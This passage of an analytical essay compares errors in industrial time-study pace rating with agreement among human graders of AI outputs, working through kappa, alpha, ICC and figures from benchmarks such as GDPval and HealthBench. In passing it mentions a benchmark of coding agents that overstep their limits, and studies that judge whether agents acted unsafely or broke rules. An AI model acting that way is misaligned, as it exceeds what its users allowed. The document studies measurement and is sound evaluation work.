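Splitting answers into sentences also raised the average correctness score of doctors' answers, from 0.78 out of 1 when physicians graded them whole to 0.99 when they graded each sentence. The AI answers were longer, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that this made them look more correct when graded whole. Physicians may also have marked whole answers down for what they left out, which a grader can't see in a single sentence.

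Grading an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 for grading it as a whole. Grading three sentences gave much the same ratings as grading six, and took about as long as grading the whole answer.

Other evidence suggests a checklist doesn't remove differences of taste. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), annotators marked checklist items as pass, fail or not applicable, and the share of passes determined a score from 1 to 5. Kappa between human annotators was 0.62 across the items, but agreement was weaker on subjective matters such as style. The study had no comparison group that gave overall scores, so we can't tell whether the checklist helped.

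A total score can be more reliable than the scores added to make it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that people grading students' written answers often agreed more on the summed score than on the individual criteria, though agreement stayed below 0.80. We would expect this if some of their errors cancelled out. This helps a developer who needs only the total, but not one who wants to know which criterion a model failed.

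An overall score and a score split into separate questions may also rank the same responses differently. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, analysed 250 AI responses that three experts had graded both with a score from 1 to 5 and with yes-or-no questions about whether the response followed the instructions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.53 on Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of responses. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods ordered about 23% of pairs differently.

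Part of the difference may come from weighting, because the share of yes answers gives trivial and essential instructions equal weight. Huynh and colleagues offer this explanation for a related result. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave overall scores, its ranking correlated at 0.54 with the experts' ranking. When it answered the yes-or-no questions separately, the correlation with the experts' own split scores was 0.46. When it answered them all at once, it said yes far too often, and the correlation was 0.17. An observer who likes a worker and marks up every factor makes a similar mistake, and asking about each criterion separately may help to prevent it.

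### Choosing between two outputs

A grader can also compare two answers and pick the better one. Suppose a grader scores each answer as its quality plus the grader's own leniency, c. If two answers have qualities A and B, the difference between their scores is (A + c) − (B + c) = A − B. The leniency cancels, so graders don't need a shared zero point.

For the same reason, the choice doesn't show how good either answer is. If both answers became much worse by the same amount, A − B would stay the same and so would the choice. A time study observer who could say only that one worker was faster than another couldn't have set a standard time for either of them.

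Small studies suggest that people agree more when they choose between two items than when they score each one. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people to judge how well captions described photographs. When they scored ten captions from 1 to 5, the average correlation between two people was 0.65. One caption received three 1s, three 2s and two 5s. When they chose between two captions, their agreement (kappa) was 0.85 for captions of different photographs and 0.78 for captions of the same one.

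A correlation and a kappa aren't directly comparable. Many of the choices were also easy, because the captions of different photographs were on average 2.6 points apart on the five-point scale in earlier ratings. Choosing also saved less than a second per question.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with direct choices more fairly by converting the ratings into choices. If an annotator gave one image a 4 and another a 3, that counted as a preference for the first. Agreement among five annotators was 0.37 when they chose directly and 0.31 when the choices came from their ratings. Choosing directly improved agreement modestly, but most of the disagreement remained.

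The most informative comparison tested choosing and splitting together. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had 18 professional translators assess machine translations in three formats: marking the errors in a single translation, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and only saying which of two translations was better. The same three translators judged each text in every format, and the researchers converted all the results into better, worse or tied. The table shows agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

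| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing only, side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Translators agreed most when they compared two translations and also marked the errors. When they only chose the better translation, they agreed barely more than when they marked errors in one translation at a time, although Song and colleagues estimate that choosing cost about a third less. They suggest that translators who only choose must weigh accuracy, style and everything else in their heads. Speed rating has the same difficulty. Agreement was low throughout, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

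Seeing the translations together also made translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English systems made the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% of the time if they saw them side by side.

The best format therefore depends on the decision. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found a similar trade-off when models did the grading. Side-by-side grading was better for ranking a fixed set of translation systems, while scoring one translation at a time was more convenient for assessing a single system. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a standard that doesn't depend on what the model is compared with.

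One way to give graders a fixed standard is to show them a reference answer that experts consider just good enough, and ask whether each new answer is better or worse. Like Mundel's film, the reference gives graders one fixed example to compare everything with. They no longer need to agree on what a score of 3 means, but the experts still have to decide which answer is just good enough.

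## What errors did time study observers make, and how large were they?

An observer could follow any of these methods correctly and still misjudge the worker's pace. Some observers rated everybody too high. Others gave ratings close to 100 whatever they saw, and even a good observer could rate the same work differently on two occasions. These errors affected wages in different ways, and a firm needed a different test to find each one. Researchers who tested practising engineers in the 1950s and 1960s found that errors were commonly larger than 5%, the tolerance engineers considered satisfactory.

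### Level, slope and scatter

A simple model describes an observer's ratings:

rating = level × [100 + slope × (true pace − 100)] + scatter

True pace here means the worker's pace as a percentage of the firm's chosen normal pace. A perfect observer has a level of 1, a slope of 1 and no scatter. An observer with a level of 1.10 and a slope of 1 rates everything 10% too high. The slope is the share of a real difference in pace that appears in the ratings. If a worker speeds up by 20 points, an observer with a level of 1 and a slope of 0.5 raises the rating by only 10. Time study engineers called such an observer flat. Scatter is the unsystematic error left after allowing for level and slope.

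Suppose a job has a normal time of 0.60 minutes, and two observers watch the same worker do it at three different paces. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume their ratings have no scatter.

| True pace | Observed time (min) | Generous observer's rating | Resulting normal time | Flat observer's rating | Resulting normal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.75 | 88 | 0.66 | 90 | 0.675 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.66 | 100 | 0.60 |
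| 120 | 0.50 | 132 | 0.66 | 110 | 0.55 |

The generous observer, with a level of 1.10, always sets a standard of 0.66 minutes, which is 10% too long. The employer overpays, but the worker gets the same standard at any pace, so gains nothing by pretending to be slow.

The flat observer correctly rates only workers at normal pace. A worker who slows down to 80 while being observed gets a normal time of 0.675 minutes. When he returns to his usual 0.60 minutes, he beats the standard by 12.5%. Without any rating, the firm would have given him 0.75 minutes, so the flat observer's rating removes half of the extra time he gained by slowing down. An honest worker who does his best at 120 gets 0.55 minutes, and has to work 9% faster than normal to meet the standard.

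An observer can also exaggerate differences in pace. With a slope of 1.5, the three ratings would be 70, 100 and 130, and the normal times would be 0.525, 0.60 and 0.65 minutes. Workers would then benefit from rushing during the study, because a faster pace would give them a longer normal time.

### What one job at several paces can show

These errors can't be told apart from a single rating. Suppose an observer rates a worker at 108 when the true pace is 120. The observer may be strict with everybody (a level of 0.9) or flat (a slope of 0.4). Telling which requires a rating at a different pace. At a true pace of 80, the strict observer would write 72 and the flat one 92.

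A firm can test for slope error without knowing the true pace. It asks a worker to do one job slowly, normally and quickly, then multiplies each observed time by the observer's rating to get a normal time. If the worker used the same method throughout, the three normal times should be equal. If they get shorter as the worker speeds up, the observer's ratings are too flat, and if they get longer, the observer exaggerates differences in pace.

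The generous observer would pass this test, because all three answers would be 0.66. Rating more paces wouldn't reveal the error, since a level error multiplies every answer by the same amount. The firm can find it only by comparing the ratings with a reference that somebody else has established, such as a film with an agreed pace. To measure scatter, the firm needs another test, in which the observer unknowingly rates the same performance more than once.

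Even a careful observer may give flat ratings. Suppose workers' true paces have a standard deviation of 13 points, as on Niebel's curve, and an observer's impression of any one worker is typically off by 10. An unusually high impression is then probably too high, and an observer who wants to minimize the typical error should move every rating towards 100. The best slope under these assumptions is 13² ÷ (13² + 10²), or about 0.63, which reduces the typical error from 10 points to about 8. But it also gives a worker at 80 an average rating of 87, which rewards anyone who slows down for the study.

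### Testing engineers with films

The largest tests used films, which let hundreds of engineers rate the same performance. In 1949–50, investigators surveyed engineers from many parts of the United States to find out whether films made by the Society for Advancement of Management, a professional body, could serve as benchmarks. They concluded that the films were suitable, and reported "excellent" agreement about the proper pace for workers on incentive pay, with no apparent differences between regions.

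A British survey the following year was less reassuring. Researchers at Birmingham University's Work Measurement Unit collected complete ratings from 626 work study engineers who had watched nine of the same films. They discarded 54 sets, about one in twelve, because the engineers' ratings were too inconsistent with each other to use.

From the other 572, they estimated how much a normal time would vary if it came from one engineer rating five cycles of a job. For the job that engineers rated most consistently, there was a 95% chance that it would fall within 8.5% of the value from an indefinitely long study. For the least consistent job the figure was 14.9%, and the average over the nine jobs was 11.4%. On a job with a normal time of 0.60 minutes, a range of plus or minus 11.4% runs from 0.53 to 0.67 minutes, or from 113 pieces an hour to 90.

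These figures cover only the engineers who passed the consistency check, so they somewhat understate the scatter across the profession. They also leave out level error, the tendency to rate consistently too high or too low, because the researchers compared short studies with long ones and a generous engineer would be equally generous in both.

Watching more cycles should narrow the range. If the errors on separate cycles were unrelated, 20 cycles would halve it to about 5.7%. That figure is optimistic, because an engineer who has just given a rating of 110 probably finds it easy to give 110 again. Ahmad and colleagues list earlier ratings, personal impressions of the worker and fatigue in a long session among the things that can unconsciously influence a judgement.

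The British researchers also compared ten regions, and only two had averages that differed significantly from the national one. Engineers in Yorkshire set times 3.8% shorter than average, and those in the Central Midlands set times 2.2% longer. Averages over large groups conceal a lot of individual error. If individual engineers' ideas of normal pace varied with a standard deviation of 10%, the average of 57 engineers, a tenth of the sample, would typically be off by only about 1.3%. The American finding that regions agreed is therefore compatible with large differences between two engineers in the same office.

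By Moores's figures, observers' ideas of a 100 pace varied by about 10% overall and 7% within companies. The ranges from the earlier survey left out these differences in level.

Researchers disagreed about whether observers were getting better. N. A. Dudley, who wrote up much of the British research in 1968, thought practice had improved considerably since 1950 because observers could now plot their own ratings on a graph and see where they were inconsistent or flat. In 1972, Moores argued that the basic limits of the rating process remained and that flatness was more pronounced than people had acknowledged.

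A film test is only useful if engineers rate films the way they rate people. Sakuma (1975), in *An Experimental Study on the Validity of Video Rating*, had raters judge specially designed work both directly and on a television monitor, and found no significant difference between the two sets of ratings. This supports using film and video, though it can't rule out a small difference. A film test also leaves out parts of the job on the shop floor, where an observer has to read a watch and take notes while rating, in front of a worker whose pay depends on the result.

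### Which work was hardest to rate?

*Situational Factors Affecting Performance‐rating Ability* (Das, Smith and colleagues, 1993) used films to test 28 analysts from five companies. It measured accuracy and consistency separately, and accuracy differed significantly between the companies. With fewer than six analysts per company on average, one unusually good or bad analyst could have affected a company's result. Still, the finding fits Moores's evidence that some companies kept their observers much closer together than others did.

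The analysts were least consistent when the worker was slow, at 60 to 80% of normal pace, more consistent between 85 and 120%, and most consistent between 125 and 145%. This is a problem for a firm that uses rating to protect itself against workers who hold back, because a worker who slows down for the study will be rated less consistently. If the observer is also flat, the rating will probably be too high as well.

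Das and colleagues found that analysts rated familiar machining work more accurately and more consistently than unfamiliar sheet metal work. Experience is the natural explanation, but machining might simply be easier to rate. Only a test with analysts who knew sheet metal work better than machining could separate the two explanations.

Analysts rated simple jobs more accurately than moderately complex or complex ones. But they rated both simple and complex jobs more consistently than moderately complex ones, so consistent ratings of a complex job were not necessarily accurate.

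Das and colleagues were surprised to find that analysts whose companies used time standards for planning rated more consistently than those whose companies used them to set incentive pay. One would hope for the opposite, since ratings that affect wages deserve more care. Perhaps pressure from both workers and managers unsettles people who set wages, but the companies may also have differed in training or in the work they did. Whether the shop had a union made no significant difference. That is mild evidence that observers in union shops don't learn to shade their ratings, but 28 analysts are too few to rule it out.

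Some parts of a job are also harder to rate than others. *An Investigation of the Validity of Synthetic Rating* (Ritzema, 1958), a Michigan State University thesis, describes rating as the least accurate part of many time standards, and unskilled elements as easier to rate than skilled ones. The thesis tested a shortcut that uses this difference. If an observer rates two unskilled elements at 120% and 125%, the skilled elements between them are given the average, 122.5%.

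The shortcut assumes that a worker who speeds up does so equally in every part of the job. Ritzema had two people with industrial experience do two assembly jobs at six levels of effort, with five cycles at each level. The proportional change in time did not differ significantly between skilled and unskilled elements. In an earlier thesis, P. H. Schwab had filmed six workers on six jobs and concluded that the same assumption was "not even remotely tenable". Ritzema objected that Schwab could not check whether the workers kept to the speeds he asked for. But Ritzema's test had only two people and could easily have missed a real difference.

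Even if the assumption holds, the shortcut does not correct level error. If an observer rates the easy elements 10% too high, the ratings for the hard ones will also be 10% too high.

### Why visible speed can mislead

Observers watched how fast a worker's hands moved, but the firm needed to know how long the movements took. The two can differ if the hands don't always follow the same path.

Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, pioneers of motion study, reported early in the twentieth century that fast and slow arm movements follow different paths. *An investigation of the effect of minute motion path variations* (Clark, 1954), a Purdue University thesis, measured such paths. Twelve naval officers studying industrial engineering moved a small metal cube between stations on a table, with some empty-handed movements in between. They worked first as fast as they could, then at about 75% of their maximum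 speed, and finally at about 50%. Two cameras at right angles recorded a mark on the knuckle of the index finger, and an electrical recorder timed each movement.

For each movement, Clark measured how far the hand strayed from a reference line on the table. The distance changed significantly with pace on all six movements in the cycle, but the direction of the change varied between workers. As they slowed down, one man's hand strayed further, another's strayed less, and a third's strayed further on some movements and less on others.

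When one man reached 18 inches forward at full speed, his hand rose to about 5.4 inches from the line on average. At the slow pace it rose to about 6.9 inches, which would make the path roughly 8% longer if the hand followed a smooth arch. Another man's hand rose slightly less when he slowed down, to 5.1 inches instead of 5.5.

Suppose two workers move their hands at the same speed, but one takes a path that is 8% longer and so needs 8% more time. An observer who judges only hand speed gives both workers the same rating, so the normal time for the worker with the longer path also comes out 8% longer. Rating was supposed to give the same normal time whichever worker the observer watched, but here it doesn't, even though the observer judged the speed correctly.

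Clark's experiment shows that this error is possible, but not how often observers made it, because nobody rated the officers. Differences between the men explained most of the variation in their paths, and pace explained the least. So the main risk may be in comparing different workers, rather than in judging one worker at two speeds. All the men started at the fastest pace and ended at the slowest, so the effect of pace is hard to separate from that of practice. Clark also measured only the furthest point of each path, not its full length or the speed of the hand along it.

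The experiment also complicates the test for slope error, which assumes the worker does the job the same way at every pace. If he takes longer paths when he slows down, an observer who rates hand speed accurately will calculate a longer normal time for the slow performance, and the ratings will look flat. If he takes shorter paths, the same observer will seem to exaggerate differences in pace.

Clark quotes a 1938 textbook by W. G. Holmes on other ways a worker's appearance can mislead an observer. An observer who has not learned a job's rhythm imagines having to think about each action, and is too impressed by a worker who does the job smoothly. Some workers also jerk their elbows or bend their backs, which makes the job look harder than it is. A worker who wanted a generous rating could do this on purpose.

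### How rating and timing errors combine

Time studies also contained timing errors. Pehkonen (1978), in *Accuracy of Timing in Some Time Study Methods*, tested people on simulated jobs in Finland and collected about 63,000 timings. The average error was 0.0083 minutes (half a second), or 6.4% of the time being measured. Accuracy fell sharply when an element lasted less than about 10 seconds.

That sounds as serious as the rating errors, but it's much easier to reduce. If timing and rating errors are unrelated, the combined percentage error is

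total error = √(timing error² + rating error²)

With a timing error of 6.4% and a rating error of 9%, the total is about 11%. If the observer times 20 cycles and averages the readings, the random timing error falls to about 1.4%. The total is then 9.1%, nearly all of it from the rating, so a better watch would make almost no difference. This calculation assumes that Pehkonen's timing figure is purely random error, though. Averaging would not remove a consistent error, such as always stopping the watch a little late.

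Pehkonen's related formula for jobs with several elements shows why it can help to rate elements separately. Suppose the 0.60-minute job consists of four 0.15-minute elements, and the observer's error on each is typically 10%. If the four errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical error for the whole job is 5%. This reduces the observer's scatter but doesn't change the level error.

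### Did observers rate within 5%?

The time study trade still claims that observers can rate accurately. According to Scott-Grant's *Performance Rating explained*, analysts who are trained and regularly re-certified achieve consistent results with "limits of accuracy within +/- 5%". Scott-Grant sells both the training and the certification, and it gives no test results to support the figure.

The claim of accuracy within 5% is unclear. If it means that 95 ratings in 100 fall within 5% of the true pace, the standard deviation of the errors has to be about 2.5%. If two ratings in three are enough, it can be about 5%. Schwab's thesis, as Ritzema describes it, used the looser reading. Schwab assumed that time studies in general practice could be wrong by up to 15% and treated this as three standard deviations, so one standard deviation was 5%.

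The British results allow a rough check. The table shows what share of results would fall within 5% if errors followed a normal curve.

| Evidence | Type of error | Standard deviation | Share within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–51 survey, most consistent job | Scatter | 4.4% | 75% |
| 1950–51 survey, average of nine jobs | Scatter | 5.8% | 61% |
| 1950–51 survey, least consistent job | Scatter | 7.6% | 49% |
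| Moores, observers in the same company | Level | 7% | 52% |
| Moores, all observers | Level | 10% | 38% |

Each row counts only one of two types of error, but a real rating contains both. Combining the 7% difference in level between colleagues with the survey's average scatter of 5.8% gives a total error of about 9%. Only about 42% of studies would then be within 5% of the company's average, which might itself be wrong.

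This is strong evidence that ordinary observers in the 1950s and 1960s did not rate within 5% most of the time. It is weaker evidence against Scott-Grant's claim, which covers only people with regular training and certification, because they might do considerably better. To find out, somebody would have to test them on unfamiliar jobs at several paces, including slow ones, without letting them practise on the same films first.

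Niebel thought that analysts in one organisation who used the same method should set standards within 5% of their team's average. This is easier than rating accurately, because a team can do it even if everyone on it has learned a normal pace that is 10% too slow. Scott-Grant calls consistency the "most essential aspect" of rating, and a certificate that tests mainly for consistency would not reveal that error.

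### Was a rough rating better than none?

A firm could have skipped the rating and used the worker's actual time. On Niebel's curve, workers' paces have a standard deviation of 13%, so the time of one randomly chosen worker would typically be about 13% away from the normal time. Rating the worker would reduce this to about 9% if that was the observer's typical error. So even the inaccurate observers in the British surveys were probably useful, though much less useful than the 5% claim suggests.

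Rating by a flat observer may improve the result very little. With a slope of 0.5, half of the difference between workers, about 6.5%, stays in the result. Combined with a typical error of 9%, this gives a total error of roughly 11%, hardly better than the 13% without rating.

Timing three workers and averaging their times, without any rating, would reduce the 13% to about 7.5%, which is more accurate than rating one worker once. Some planners worked this way. Pehkonen reports that Finnish time standards for farm jobs came from average times with no correction for pace, and that researchers elsewhere in Scandinavia seldom used rating in farming or forestry.

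Averaging workers' times makes sense when planning a harvest, because the workers gain little by misleading the planner. In a factory on piece rates, all three workers have the same reason to slow down, so averaging their times doesn't remove the slowdown. Rating, despite its errors, gave the firm a way to correct for it.

### Averaging several observers

Niebel recommended at least three independent studies of the same job, and used an experiment to show that this reduced the rating error. When observers' errors are unrelated, averaging their ratings divides the scatter by the square root of the number of observers. Three observers who each have a scatter of 9% therefore produce an average with a scatter of 9 ÷ √3, or 5.2%.

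The studies have to be independent. If the second observer sees the first one's rating before recording their own, the two errors will be related, and the average will improve less than the formula predicts. Having one observer do all three studies also helps less, because each study contains that observer's level error.

Averaging ratings from more observers does not reduce an error that all of them share. The next table shows how often the average rating would be within 5% of the truth, both for observers who are right on average and for observers who all learned a normal pace that makes their ratings 10% too high.

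| Number of observers | Scatter of the average | Within 5%, no shared bias | Within 5%, shared bias of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 42% | 24% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 66% | 17% |
| 9 | 3% | 90% | 5% |

Averaging the ratings of several observers works very well when they have no shared bias, but makes a satisfactory result less likely when they do. Suppose a worker's true pace is 100 and observers tend to rate it at 110. A single observer sometimes gets close to the truth because a low error happens to cancel the bias, but the average of nine observers is almost always near 110. The same arithmetic applies when a developer asks several graders to score each AI output.

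In Moores's figures for British companies, observers' ideas of a 100 pace had a standard deviation of 10% across the country and 7% within companies. These figures suggest that the companies' own averages also had a standard deviation of about 7%, since 7² + 7² is close to 10². Averaging the ratings of three observers from one company would reduce their individual errors but not the error they shared, so their average would still typically be about 8% from the national one, compared with about 6% for three observers from different companies.

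A firm that wanted to guard against its own rating habits would therefore have gained more from adding one outside observer than another colleague. But the outsider would only have brought the firm's ratings closer to the national average, which was itself a convention.

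## How closely do human graders of AI outputs agree?

Time study researchers could show observers a film with an agreed pace and measure how far off each rating was. Most AI outputs have no agreed score, so researchers usually have two or more people grade the same outputs and report how well the graders agree. Agreement ranges from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Differences between tasks explain much of that range, but the same set of verdicts can also look good or poor depending on which statistic a researcher reports.

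### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 outputs as pass or fail.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First grader fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 85 of the 100 outputs, a raw agreement of 85%. But both pass most outputs, so they would often agree even if they never read them. If one passed a random 88% and the other a random 87%, they would both pass 76.6% of the outputs (0.88 × 0.87) and both fail 1.6% (0.12 × 0.13), agreeing on about 78% by chance.

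Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) ÷ (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. If the graders had instead both passed 43 outputs, both failed 42, and split on the other 15, raw agreement would still be 85%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.70.

A low kappa can therefore result from rare failures rather than careless graders. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports this problem in its comparison of model graders with people. Some measures had so few violations that chance agreement was close to 100%, and a handful of disagreements lowered kappa to about zero.

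Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less than kappa does on how common each verdict is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question about completeness 11.8% of the time. Their answers had a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85, so they must have matched about 88% of the time.

For the 100 outputs in the table, AC1 would be 0.81, mainly because both graders passed the same 80 easy outputs. Whether AC1 or the kappa of 0.31 is more useful depends on what a "fail" means. If it means that the model helped somebody commit a crime, kappa is the better warning, because the graders mostly disagree about which outputs are bad. The second grader failed only 5 of the 12 outputs that the first grader failed.

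### Scores on a scale

Ordinary kappa counts any difference as a disagreement. That is too harsh on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 and a 5 nearly agree. Weighted kappa gives two graders partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha can do the same for any number of graders, even if some of them skipped some items:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher chooses how much weight to give each difference between scores. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) follows the convention that an alpha above 0.667 supports tentative conclusions and one above 0.80 supports strong claims. These thresholds stay the same however serious a wrong decision would be.

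The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the outputs. Its two versions can give very different values. Suppose a strict grader gives three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a generous grader gives them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency version is 1 because it leaves out the one-point gap between the graders, while the absolute agreement version counts that gap as error and is 0.67.

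Consistency is enough for ranking models that both graders have scored. But suppose a developer will release a model only if its answers average at least 3.5. The strict grader's average is 3 and the generous grader's is 4, so the decision depends on who did the grading. Ordinary correlations also ignore how high or low each grader scores overall, so a high correlation doesn't show that two graders would lead to the same decision.

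### How many graders are enough?

Averaging several graders' scores makes the result more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much, where r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders:

reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) used an archive in which about 80 trained raters had each scored 140 recordings, nearly all of people speaking English as a second language. For fluency, one rater's reliability was 0.371. Three raters would reach (3 × 0.371) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.371), or about 0.64. It would take seven to reach 0.80, and 80 raters reach 0.98.

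The 0.98 doesn't test the formula, because Uehara calculated it from the 80 raters' scores and then used the formula to work back to 0.371. A better check is the average correlation between two raters, which was about 0.40, fairly close to 0.371.

In the speech archive, the mean correlation between a rater's scores and the consensus was 0.62, while the median was 0.73. The two figures come from slightly different sets of recordings, but the gap suggests that a minority of raters did much worse than the rest, which a study with two or three graders couldn't show. Speech raters differ from graders of AI outputs, but a developer who hires one trained grader could easily get one who does as badly as that minority.

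The formula assumes that graders are trying to measure the same thing and that their errors are unrelated. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) shows how low agreement can be when graders aren't trying to measure the same thing. Three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, with an ICC of 0.087 for one expert and 0.22 for the average of three. Alpha was −0.20, which means their scores differed more than random scores would.

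By the formula, averaging the scores of 42 experts would raise the ICC from 0.087 to 0.80. But when one of these experts scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low, because they disagreed about what an AI should do for someone in distress. The average would be a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse.

### Finished professional work

In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, professionals judge work of the kind they do themselves, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Experts from 44 occupations compared models' work on 220 tasks with a human professional's, without labels to show which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts classed each piece of AI work as better than, as good as or worse than the human work (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on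 real-world tasks*, 2025).

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Two people choosing among the three verdicts at random would score about 56%, and two picking a winner by coin toss would score 50%. Corrected for chance on those assumptions, agreement is roughly 0.34 to 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues didn't report kappa or alpha, on the grounds that the verdicts are ordered, but weighted kappa and alpha can both handle ordered verdicts.

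Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement, because the experts spent a long time on each comparison. They often considered structure, style, format and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, did especially well on appearance and OpenAI's GPT-5 on accuracy, so experts who weigh those qualities differently could disagree about these models.

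The experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. We should therefore expect agreement to fall as models improve, and developers will need more graders to detect the same difference. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a later variant uses a panel of three model graders instead of human experts, so it won't show whether agreement among experts has fallen.

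Agreement of around 70% is also common when people choose between ordinary chatbot answers. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group agreed about 77% of the time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, two annotators choosing an answer agreed 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. We can't tell from these similar figures whether graders have improved since 2022, because the answers they compare have become much better and longer.

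### Medical answers

In HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, physicians decide whether a model's response meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.37.

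In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, which was no higher than the raw agreement in the original. Kappa was higher, at 0.51, because the Japanese physicians gave about as many fails as passes, so chance agreement was only 50%.

OpenAI later produced HealthBench Professional, a benchmark based on conversations between clinicians and models. OpenMFM's review of it, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example. Adjudication gives each example a settled answer, but that answer doesn't show how far the physicians disagreed before they discussed it.

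Differences in leniency explain little of the disagreement in the original HealthBench data. Physicians' tendencies to say "met" or "not met" accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while the criterion being judged accounted for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the other 81.8% of the variation to the individual case. That share includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement between graders, because their statistical model had no separate term for the quality of each response. A rough calculation can avoid this problem by using only disagreement on the same case. Two physicians differ on the same case about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11. Leniency contributes 0.0043 of that, or about 4%, so the conclusion about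 leniency holds.

When a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds that graders disagreed were about two and a half times those for a question with no uncertainty. When the medical facts themselves were uncertain, the odds hardly changed. A developer could therefore prevent some disagreement by telling graders the patient's age or current medicines, but probably not much, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variance.

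### Meaning, facts and style

Experts can disagree widely even when they have a narrow question and detailed guidance. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), models translated English sentences into another language and back. Three professional linguists scored 300 of the results from 1 to 5 for how much of the original meaning they kept. For most sentences, the linguists had a written statement of the meaning to look for, and for the hardest ones they also had sample translations for scores of 5, 3 and 1. Their instructions were to ignore wording and style.

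Two linguists gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point 79% of the time. In the other 21% of cases, their scores differed by at least two points, enough to separate "fully preserved" from "a substantive component is lost". Alpha was 0.69, just above the threshold for tentative conclusions.

Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of translations from each part of the scale. They regard this as a stringent test because most ordinary translations score near the top. This even spread probably did make identical scores less common, but alpha tends to rise when the items vary widely in quality, so the linguists' alpha would probably be lower on a typical batch of translations.

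The same people can agree well on one question and hardly at all on another. In *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists assessed AI-written teaching material. Alpha was 0.66 for textbook summaries, 0.49 for the relevance of research papers, and 0.05 for the quality of multiple-choice questions. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the last figure, because the same two radiologists assessed all three. The researchers suggest that graders of multiple-choice questions need more detailed guidelines.

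A single overall coefficient can hide how much agreement varies between criteria. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for several graders) of 0.54 for answers from a drug discovery agent. Graders agreed most on completeness and least on whether an answer kept to the scope of the question. The overall figure is higher than the average of the kappas for each criterion because it pools the scores from all of them. If nearly every answer scores 5 for clarity and 2 for completeness, two graders will seem to agree well on the pooled scores, even if they can't agree on which answer is clearer.

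Researchers seldom report agreement on style by itself. The results of *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* and *CQA-Eval* fit the idea that people agree more about facts than about taste. We can't confirm it by comparing M-GATE, which excluded style, with GDPval, which allowed it, because the two benchmarks also differ in their graders, scales and length of work.

### Judgements of conduct

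Agreement varies most when people judge how an AI system behaved. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators read records of agents using a computer and decided whether each agent had acted safely, acted unsafely or failed to carry out the task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) gave a similar choice to two professionals who judged agents operating a phone. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a response broke a particular rule. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) had two annotators check how medical assistants handled interruptions, including whether the assistants still provided the information they were supposed to.

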